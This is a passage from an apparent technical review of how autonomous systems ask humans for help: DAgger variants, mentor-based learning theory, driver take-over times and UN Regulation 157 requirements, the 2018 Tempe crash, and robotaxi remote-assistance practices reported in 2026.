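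The SafeDAgger experiments used TORCS, a racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a rule-based program that knew the exact positions of other cars, while the policy had only a camera image. A policy trained on ordinary demonstrations drove the test tracks perfectly when the expert could take over, with the expert driving 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly without help.

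DAgger would have needed labels for up to 390,000 states per round. SafeDAgger used 70,000 labels over all three rounds, about 6% of DAgger's maximum for the same number of rounds. SafeDAgger also improved faster than DAgger did when trained on random samples of the same size, so choosing difficult states made each label more useful.

The safety policy's decisions seemed to depend mainly on whether other cars were present and whether a sharp curve was coming, which are signs of difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. The expert also took over instantly. A person in the expert's place would be needed 7% of the time, or about four minutes of every hour, possibly split into many short interruptions.

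#### EnsembleDAgger

A fixed limit on how far the policy's action may differ from the expert's can be too strict on an empty road and too loose beside a wall. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore adds a limit on the policy's uncertainty. The policy is an ensemble, and it may act only if its average action is close enough to the expert's and the variance among its members' actions is low enough. Otherwise the expert acts.

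The researchers tested this by balancing a simulated pendulum and by teaching a simulated two-legged robot to run. In one pendulum experiment, they tested each limit on its own. With the variance limit, the pendulum never left the region from which the expert could recover in any of 30 repetitions of six training rounds. With the disagreement limit, some runs failed at each of the two settings tested. The policy sometimes matched the expert by chance in a dangerous, unfamiliar state, so the disagreement limit let it act.

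Menda and colleagues did not try to reduce the number of requests and report no reduction. Checking for disagreement requires the expert's action, and *CubeDAgger* (2025), a successor method, describes the expert as supplying one at every step. The variance limit alone would let the policy act in familiar states without an expert. Relying on it means assuming that familiar states are safe, but squeezing past a delivery van on a narrow street can be both familiar and risky.

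#### HG-DAgger

In *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the human decides when to take over. A person watched the policy drive, took the wheel when the car seemed to be getting into danger, and gave control back once it was safe. Only the human's corrections went into the training data. Taking the wheel also lets the human feel how the car responds, whereas under DAgger their steering may have no effect or only an intermittent one.

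The car had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. The researchers ran the task in simulation and with a real car that drove around simulated obstacles. In the real car, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger and behaviour-cloned policies had one collision each, and the DAgger policy left the road once while the behaviour-cloned policy left it six times. Each policy drove only about a kilometre, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

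Kelly and colleagues also used the human's decisions to take over to create an automatic trigger. They recorded the ensemble's uncertainty at each takeover and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulated tests that started close to obstacles, the policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when its initial uncertainty was above the threshold as when it was below. Even below the threshold, the policy collided about once every 1.6 km, so it was not safe enough to drive alone.

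The paper does not report how many interventions were saved. All methods received about the same number of expert labels, but HG-DAgger needed fewer in the last round because the policy was already avoiding danger. The person had to watch constantly, so fewer corrections did not free them to do anything else.

Human-gated training remains useful for robots. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025) compared a policy trained on 60 full demonstrations of scooping rice with one trained on 20 full demonstrations and 40 short corrections. The second set took 46% less time to record, and the policy trained on it moved 49 grams of rice per trial, compared with 41 for the first.

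#### ThriftyDAgger

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, dealt with situations that are familiar but risky by adding a prediction of failure. The robot asks if either of these conditions holds:

- novelty, the variance among the members of an ensemble, is above a threshold
- risk is above a threshold, where risk is 1 minus a learned estimate of the chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less.

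The user chooses a budget, such as requests in 1% of time steps, and the software sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it. The human keeps control until the robot's action is close to theirs and the risk has fallen below its median. This makes interventions longer but avoids rapid switching between human and robot.

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. LazyDAgger, one of the methods compared, is a version of SafeDAgger with longer interventions. The table gives averages for successful attempts during training, then success rates after training.

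| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger needed 77% fewer interventions than SafeDAgger and 41% fewer than HG-DAgger, but more than twice as many human actions as either. Based on these averages, it takes less of a person's time than SafeDAgger if each switch of attention to the robot takes more than about 8 time steps, and less than HG-DAgger if each switch takes more than about 38. The HG-DAgger comparison leaves out the time a person spends constantly watching the robot, which that method requires.

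ThriftyDAgger asks for help when a situation is novel or risky. Removing either condition lowered its unaided success rate from 73% to 49%, so the two conditions seem to detect different problems. In a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger needed 7.9 interventions per session, compared with 22.1 for SafeDAgger and 10.6 for HG-DAgger. The robots also completed more tasks with ThriftyDAgger.

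A budget avoids the calibration problem, because the risk estimate only has to rank states correctly. But it fixes how often the robot asks for help, not how safe the robot is. With a 1% budget, the robot asks in the riskiest 1% of states, even if the risk in those states is only one in a million. In the ring task, the robot asked because of novelty in 1.15% of steps and because of risk in another 0.79%, so the total was almost twice the nominal budget. On a 1% budget, a car that makes ten decisions a second would ask for help roughly once every ten seconds, so a fleet would need a much smaller budget.

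### Learning when to yield control

A system could also learn when to ask, instead of comparing a score with a threshold. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2022), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, trained a simulated navigation agent to choose what to ask for as well as when. Its success rate in unfamiliar buildings was up to seven times that of an agent without help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a summary from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, concluded that asking when uncertain mostly helps agents that have learned the wrong goal, but that current methods have substantial weaknesses.

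*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder version of the problem that is closer to deployment. A novice policy that has mastered its training tasks faces changed tasks in testing, and at each step a coordination policy decides whether the novice or an expert acts. The coordination policy has to learn to make this choice without access to the expert or the test tasks. Each step the expert takes subtracts a share α of the average reward per step, and the overall score is the area under the curve of total reward as α goes from 0 to 1. Like a risk-coverage curve, this score covers a range of trade-offs.

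One study compared 23 methods in 19 environments, which included mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. No method was best in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, at a well-chosen frequency, was often competitive with methods that used the novice policy's uncertainty. Simple confidence scores did significantly better than an out-of-distribution detector in ten environments.

Asking at random worked in these tests but probably would not work in driving. The novice often did badly on the changed tasks, so help was useful at many moments. Robotaxis rarely fail, and one that asked at random in 1% of scenes would catch only about 1% of its failures.

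Danesh and colleagues also looked for the cause of the poor results. A coordination policy trained directly on the test tasks, with access to the expert, did much better in ten environments, so better timing was possible, but the simple thresholds could not express it. In 15 environments, policies that received the raw observations did better than those that received only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. Apparently, the novice's own signals lacked some information about when it needed help.

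Their way of choosing between methods could be useful for driving. They trained a deliberately weak novice on fewer tasks and used the normal novice as its expert, so they could rehearse asking for help without a real expert. Methods chosen this way had the best result in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the experts were still simulated. They answered immediately, and asking them carried a fixed penalty.

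### Learning without being wrong

Theorists have studied whether a system can avoid serious errors while needing less and less help. In 2008, Lihong Li and colleagues introduced one framework, "knows what it knows" learning. For each input, the learner either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know" and then receives the correct answer. With high probability, every answer it gives must be accurate, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must not exceed a fixed limit.

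A simple learner that can ask for help starts with a list of possible rules, one of which is correct. When all the remaining rules agree, the learner uses their answer. Otherwise it asks a human and removes every rule that gave a wrong answer. Each request removes at least one rule, so a learner with 1,000 rules asks at most 999 times. An ensemble works similarly but lacks the guarantee, because it contains only a few of the rules that fit the data.

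A learner that must never be wrong may need a lot of help. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 junctions has a special rule, and the learner does not know which. It could treat every junction as normal and be wrong about only one, but to avoid that one mistake it might have to ask about 999 junctions.

### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows small risks but requires the total risk to stay low. At each step, an agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, after action a in situation x. The probability of avoiding catastrophe on all T steps is the product of these values. The agent should do almost as well as the mentor over all T steps, and the share of steps on which it asks should approach zero as T grows.

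The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. To use them elsewhere, it needs an assumption called local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

for some constant K. In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds little risk.

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even under this assumption, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero becomes almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe as T grows. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows all the situations in advance.

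The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from the mentor's answer in one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. The agent has no answer for at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong about half the time there, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. With K = 1, each wrong choice carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

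The rate of asking can safely fall to zero if the mentor's behaviour also follows a learnable pattern. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that class must be simple enough to have either finite Littlestone dimension or finite VC dimension. Finite Littlestone dimension limits how many mistakes a good learner can make, even if an adversary chooses the situations. Finite VC dimension is a weaker limit on how flexible the class is, so it also requires that situations not be concentrated too heavily in any small region.

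1. It gives each candidate policy a weight, and chooses one at random according to the weights.
2. It looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the action this policy proposes.
3. If even that situation is too different, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. It also asks at random from time to time, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor.

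The weights keep wrong actions rare, and the similarity check keeps each one cheap. Together they make the total extra risk approach zero.

In that model, each action is judged only on the situation at hand. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to settings in which a bad action can leave the agent permanently worse off. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that crashes gets no credit for behaving well afterwards. The average gap per step and the rate of asking both approach zero.

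The rate of asking can fall extremely slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the upper bound on the rate shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one number and about four million times as many with ten, and describing a driving scene takes far more than ten numbers. The bound is for an agent that starts with no data, so a car with a large training set might do much better. The researchers expect initial data to help significantly, but say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

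*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a related result for an agent with several mentors. The agent consults them less and less often, yet its performance still approaches that of the best mentor. Within a certain class of simple events, its own policy never triggers one before a mentor has.

### Do the assumptions hold on the road?

The theorems assume that a mentor answers every request, but a remote worker may be busy with another car, or a tunnel may block the connection. Even if the rate of asking falls to zero, the total number of requests can keep growing. If a fixed share goes unanswered, the car can face a growing number of unfamiliar situations alone, and the similarity check does not limit the risk in them. The guarantee would then need a fallback, such as stopping, that is safe whenever nobody answers.

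The mentor also answers before the scene changes. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 140 metres during a ten-second wait, so the answer may come after the junction. The car could ask earlier, but it would have to predict the scene it will need help with. Zhang and Cho trained one version of their safety policy to predict disagreement a second ahead and found a similar trend, but most people need more than a second to understand a new scene. If the car stops first, it has time to ask, but it must be able to stop safely.

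Local generalisation is the hardest assumption to defend. An officer's raised palm and beckoning hand may differ by only a few pixels but require opposite actions. The same is true of an open ramp and one closed by two cones. The inequality can still hold if K is very large, but the bounds on risk grow with K and may become too large to be useful.

Plaut and colleagues reasonably answer that the description of a situation does not have to be an image, and that a good description would place the two gestures far apart. The agent only needs a way to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones, not the description itself. But such a measure is close to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, and the density scores in Advani and colleagues' test were far from that.

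Human drivers also sometimes crash. Suppose the mentor has a 0.00001 chance of a catastrophe in each scene. Over a million scenes, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe would be only about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. An agent that does almost as well as the mentor could therefore still be nearly certain to crash. Plaut and colleagues also prove a version of their result for the sum of the risks, which remains meaningful for a fleet. It implies that the agent's expected number of catastrophes exceeds the mentor's by an amount that approaches zero.

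Finally, the bound on requests depends on how widely situations vary. If new vehicles, road layouts and traffic rules keep widening that range, the rate of requests may not fall to zero. A fleet that keeps meeting new types of situation, as in the long-tail example, may need human help for as long as it operates.

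## Asking the person in the car to take over

The mentors in those theorems answer at once. A person in the driver's seat may first have to put down a phone, look up and work out what is happening, while the car keeps moving. At Level 3, where this person is allowed to stop watching the road, safety depends on how quickly they take over and how well they drive afterwards.

### From the alert to the first action

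Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres a second, while the person in the driver's seat watches a film. The system detects roadworks it cannot handle and asks the person to drive. The times below are invented but typical of experiments.

1. At 0 seconds, the car sounds an alert and stops the film.
2. At 1 second, after 28 metres, the person looks at the road.
3. At 2 seconds, after 56 metres, they have their hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake.
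4. At 3 seconds, after 83 metres, they brake or steer for the first time.
5. Over the next few seconds, they check the mirrors, notice a lorry in the next lane and see why the car asked.
6. They pick a gap, change lanes and gradually settle back into normal driving.

Take-over time usually means the time from the request to the person's first deliberate braking or steering. Researchers often count an action as deliberate once the person has turned the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). In the example, take-over time is 3 seconds and ends before the person has understood the scene.

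*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measurements. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, and only five of the studies used a real car. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 76 metres. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

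How quickly people took over depended heavily on what they were doing before the request. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average, or 37 metres at 100 km/h, while a hands-free visual task added 0.29 seconds. Having their eyes closed added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this. People were a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so the results are somewhat optimistic for real driving, where months may pass between requests.

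People also responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to requests with a sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, again in a small number of studies.

### People use the time they have

A short take-over time may only mean that people were in a hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that people took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. In one experiment, people given a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds on average, presumably because they saw no reason to act sooner.

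Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied take-overs without time pressure in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). They had 26 people drive a simulator at about 113 km/h and asked them at intervals, with no danger ahead, to take control or hand it back. Drivers typically took about four and a half seconds to resume control when they had nothing else to do, and about six seconds when reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h would travel more than 700 metres.

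The same two researchers also reviewed 25 earlier studies. The most common warning times were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, and people took over after an average of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, respectively. With 7 seconds of warning instead of 3, people took about two seconds longer to act but still had about two more seconds to deal with the hazard.

Designers need to allow more than the average take-over time. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals can be much slower than the mean, and that collisions come from these outliers. Liang and colleagues found that take-over times are usually skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. If individual times followed a log-normal distribution, which has this shape, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, about 1 person in 60 would need more than 7 seconds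 and about 1 in 460 would need more than 10. A fleet making 10,000 requests a day would then have about 160 responses that took longer than 7 seconds, including about 22 that took longer than 10.

There is less evidence from real cars. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 take-overs from four manufacturers, whose average take-over times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These are mostly shorter than the simulator times. But the people were probably test drivers supervising prototypes, who would already have been watching the road, so their times would not apply to someone watching a film.

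Even a driver who reacts quickly can't help if the warning comes too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, from 2025, tested two real cars in situations at the limits of what their systems could do. When the cars drifted out of their lane, one issued its take-over request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. At 100 km/h, a car travels 13 to 16 metres in that time.

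### From the first action to driving well

A driver who has touched the brake may still be unable to deal with the hazard. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to prevent a collision. It also describes studies in which drivers could hardly regain stable control in some situations. The researchers who ran those studies recommended that the car stop in such cases without asking the driver first.

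In *Transition to manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before their steering was stable again. At 100 km/h, a car covers about a kilometre in that time. The drivers held their lane less steadily over that distance, though they were not out of control for all of it, and the road there may have been unusually difficult.

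| Event | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First action, average in Zhang and colleagues | 2.7 s | 76 m |
| Control resumed without time pressure, nothing else to do | about 4.5 s | 125 m |
| Control resumed without time pressure, while reading | about 6 s | 167 m |
| Slowest response without time pressure | almost 26 s | more than 700 m |
| Steering stable again | 35–40 s | 970–1,110 m |

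The speed and quality of a take-over also seem to depend on different things. In a simulator experiment, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, but how well they then drove depended more on their spare mental capacity. An alert that gets drivers' hands to the wheel sooner may therefore do little to improve their driving.

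More warning helps up to a point. Experimenters have long used 7 seconds as the standard warning time for distracted drivers, but some of the studies in Liang and colleagues' review found that people still understand the situation poorly after 7 seconds. Researchers recommend warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these warning times leave 6 seconds between the driver's first action and the point where the automation reaches its limit, more than twice the average take-over time.

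A driver who is asked to take over very early sees an ordinary road and may conclude that the request was a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting each driver's take-over time from signals such as where they are looking and what they are holding, and adding a buffer. A person holding a tablet would then get an earlier warning than one already watching the road. The system would also have to predict well in advance that it will need help, which is possible for a motorway exit but much harder for a scene that the policy misreads.

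### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator is also supposed to notice when the automation fails, but Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens.

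Skills also fade without practice. An operator who has been controlling a process by hand knows its recent history and what it is likely to do next, while one who has just started paying attention has to work this out. Bainbridge concluded that an operator who rarely intervenes may need more training than one who controls the process all the time.

In a car, better automation makes all of this worse. If someone uses automated driving for an hour a day and the system needs them to take over once every 100 hours, they take over three or four times a year. If the system becomes ten times as reliable, the driver takes over about once every three years and probably won't remember how the last time went.

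The improvement can still be worthwhile. If the driver fails in 5% of take-overs at first and in 20% after the system becomes more reliable, failed take-overs still fall from one every 2,000 hours to one every 5,000. Bainbridge's argument shows that engineers cannot assume the human backup stays as good as it was in early tests, but not that automation with a human backup is always more dangerous than driving by hand.

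The argument also applies differently to Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 relies on the driver to monitor the road constantly, which people do poorly, while a Level 3 driver is less aware of what is happening on the road when the request to take over comes.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away.

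The software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then switched several times between different labels, including bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to such an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to intervene in the meantime. But the system alerted the driver only after the delay, 0.2 seconds before impact, which is a small fraction of the time a driver realistically needs to take over.

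Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and the NTSB concluded that the driver had been distracted by a television show streaming on a phone. Vasquez looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that usually works. The company had recently reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked recordings from the camera inside the car.

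The Tempe crash is evidence about supervision more than about take-over requests, because Vasquez was supposed to watch the road the whole time, as a Level 2 driver must. It was also a single crash, involving an experimental system with several other design faults. Still, it shows what can happen when a detector fails and the designers count on a person to notice. The system's changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, but the system did not detect this, so it did not ask for help until almost the last moment.

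### Why Google stopped relying on drivers

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had seen similar inattention several years earlier. In 2012, it let employees from outside the project commute in cars that could drive themselves on freeways. The employees promised to keep watching the road and knew that cameras in the car were recording them. The company later reported that one employee turned around to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was going 65 mph (about 105 km/h).

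In 2017, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, showed reporters recordings of people putting on make-up or falling asleep during these tests. He said the drivers had lost awareness of their surroundings, which made it hard for them to take over. Google dropped the feature and decided to build cars that would not need a person to drive at short notice.

This was a company trial, and Google published no count of how often people stopped paying attention. The result also helps justify the product Waymo went on to sell. But the employees had good reason to behave well, and some still stopped watching the road soon after they found the car could drive, so ordinary customers would probably be no more careful.

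### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Regulators have tried to make the handover safe by specifying how the car must ask. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

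The regulation calls a take-over request a transition demand. After the system issues one, the following happens:

1. Any film or game on the car's own displays stops at once.
2. The system keeps driving. It may slow down, but normally it must not stop.
3. If the driver hasn't responded, the warning becomes more insistent after 4 seconds at the latest.
4. The driver takes hold of the wheel, and the system checks that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or have turned their head towards the driving task, before it lets go.
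5. If the driver still does not respond, the car may begin to stop by itself, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure.

For an event that the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough that the car could still stop before reaching it. If the car keeps its speed v for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the usual upper limit, the distance it needs is

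10v + v²/8.

This comes to about 374 metres at 100 km/h and 524 metres at 130 km/h. For unexpected events, such as bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, the system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem.

The regulation also requires the car to check continually that the driver is available. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and it issues a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds.

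These checks should detect the sleeping commuter in Google's recordings, and possibly the one searching the back seat. They are much less useful for judging what the driver understands. Somebody absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head, and a person can look at the road for a second without noticing that the lane ahead is closed.

### The case for asking the driver

The case for Level 3 is that its driver has a much easier job than Uber's safety driver had. On a divided motorway, nobody should be walking across the road or driving towards the car. Regulation 157 requires the system to handle sudden dangers itself, by braking as hard as necessary or swerving, so the driver does not have to react within two seconds when a car cuts in. The driver mostly has to take over before an exit, in heavy rain or where the lane markings end, and can usually do so with 10 seconds of warning.

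A person in the car also has some advantages over a remote one. They can see in every direction, feel how the car moves and drive it without a data connection. They may also know the road. An unnecessary request interrupts them for only a few seconds, whereas a false alarm to a remote centre takes up a worker whom another car may need.

The system may fail to request a takeover when it misreads an unfamiliar scene. The United Nations requires it to recognise all situations in which it needs to hand back control, but a rule cannot ensure that a detector will do so. At the ramp closed with two cones, for example, the policy steers in with high confidence and the car issues no request. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road might step in anyway, but a Level 3 driver is allowed to watch a film, so a missed detection is more likely to end in a crash at Level 3.

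Very late detection can also leave the driver too little time. A car travelling at 100 km/h that first recognises a fallen load 150 metres ahead will reach it in 5.4 seconds. Most people would have touched the controls by then, but many would not yet have understood the scene. The car has to start braking itself, as the regulation demands, and the driver helps only afterwards, if at all. Take-over requests therefore work best for limits the system can predict, and they add the least protection in scenes where a learned policy is most likely to fail without warning.

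A narrow domain reduces the number of such scenes, but it also limits how much of a journey the system can drive. This limit has proved a serious problem for the companies selling the system.

### Level 3 cars at the end of 2026

Carmakers have withdrawn most of the Level 3 systems they had put on sale. According to InsideEVs, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first Level 3 system certified in the United States, and the only one when the company paused it. It had been available there since late 2023, at speeds up to 40 mph (64 km/h). The S-Class, updated in January 2026, no longer offers it. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

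BMW has also dropped its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series because of weak demand, though it is continuing development, as Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its system before selling any. 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese report on the three companies' retreat, cites an analysis by the data firm Mobility Global, which blames the systems' narrow operating conditions, high cost and low use. The report adds that manufacturers face higher testing costs and more legal risk at Level 3 because they take on part of the driver's responsibility.

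In October 2026, only two models had Level 3 permits in China, Changan's Deepal SL03 and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S6, according to 新浪网's *我国L3级自动驾驶准入车型有哪些？* (2026). Private buyers cannot get either car with Level 3 driving. 新浪汽车's *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (2026) reports that selected companies operate the cars on specified roads, in a single lane, at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and 80 km/h in Beijing. The public can ride in them as taxi passengers.

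Some manufacturers still expect a market for these systems. Changan plans to start mass-producing Level 3 cars in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026). General Motors intends to introduce a system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

The reported reasons for the retreat are mainly commercial, so it is not evidence that take-overs failed on the road. But it leaves few privately owned Level 3 cars in which to study how ordinary people respond to take-over requests after months of uneventful driving. Simulator studies cannot show this, because their participants usually drive for an hour or two and know that researchers are watching.

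Mercedes is instead introducing hands-free driving on motorways at speeds of up to 130 km/h, first in Germany at the end of 2026 and then in the United States during 2027. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, reports that drivers must always be ready to take over. The new system works on more roads and at higher speeds than Drive Pilot, but the driver must again watch a system that rarely needs help, which Google's employees failed to keep doing on their commutes.

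## Asking a remote human for advice

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over. When its software has low confidence in what to do, it can send a question to a worker in an operations centre, who may be on another continent. The automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving the car during this remote assistance.

The most detailed public account of how this works comes from letters that seven companies sent to Edward Markey, a US senator, in February and March 2026. Aurora runs driverless trucks, while May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox mainly work on passenger cars and robotaxis. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) likens Aurora's remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight throughout, because its agents deal with a car only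 when the car requests help. All seven companies were defending their practices to a critic, so the letters are better evidence of how they designed the process than of how well it works.

### One request from start to finish

Motional's letter describes what its robotaxis do in situations like reaching a hotel's pick-up area where cones and a temporary sign block the usual lane.

1. The ADS recognises that the traffic controls are unusual and stops the car.
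2. It sends the operations centre a request, with information about the scene and its own proposed plan.
3. An agent looks at the scene through the car's outside cameras and sensors. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to reach the outer lane.
4. The ADS checks its surroundings again and follows the path only if it is safe at that moment. If something is in the way, the car does not go.
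5. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

The companies differ in what triggers a request. May Mobility's cars request help when their plan would take them outside the driving behaviour the company has approved in advance. Either a Tesla or its passengers can request help. Waymo's ADS may request help even when it could confidently proceed, because the company treats the answer as an extra check. This low threshold makes sense if a request causes little disruption. The car does not have to wait for the answer, and Waymo states in its letter that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. The requests that the car cannot resolve alone are probably harder than average.

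Waymo's software passes each request to an available agent certified for that type of task. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see the car's planned actions. Seeing the plan is useful because an agent who knows only the scene might approve "going ahead" without realising that the planned path passes on the wrong side of a cone.

A car can ask a remote agent for several kinds of help. In the simplest case, the agent answers a yes-or-no question about a fact, such as whether a bus has its warning lights on. In the next simplest, the agent approves or rejects a plan the car proposes. The agent may also suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo's staff have more mundane tasks too, such as checking whether a car is clean or empty.

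An ADS can check a suggested path fairly easily. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed merging again, and the car did so. May Mobility's ADS can likewise reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. The car's sensors can detect whether the path is free, whatever the agent believes. An answer about a fact is harder to check, because the ADS asks for one when its own sensors have not established the fact.

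Companies can also learn from the answers. Motional uses plans its agents reviewed as training data, much as DAgger uses an expert's corrections. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After Motional improved lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles, that share fell to about 6%. The share could also have fallen because other requests became more common, and none of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars ask for help.

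### Where advice ends and driving begins

The table shows what each company permitted its remote staff to do in early 2026, according to its letter.

| Company | What remote staff may do | May they drive the car? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's own | No |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | No |
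| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, move the car a short distance | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No, but they have an unused tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph (3 km/h) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |

Tesla's staff may take direct control of a car only if every other option has failed, the car is stopped, and the automated driving system grants them access. According to Tesla's letter, the purpose is to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it.

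Waymo built a tool for cars that have stopped partly in a lane of a fast road. With it, a specially trained agent in the United States could prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

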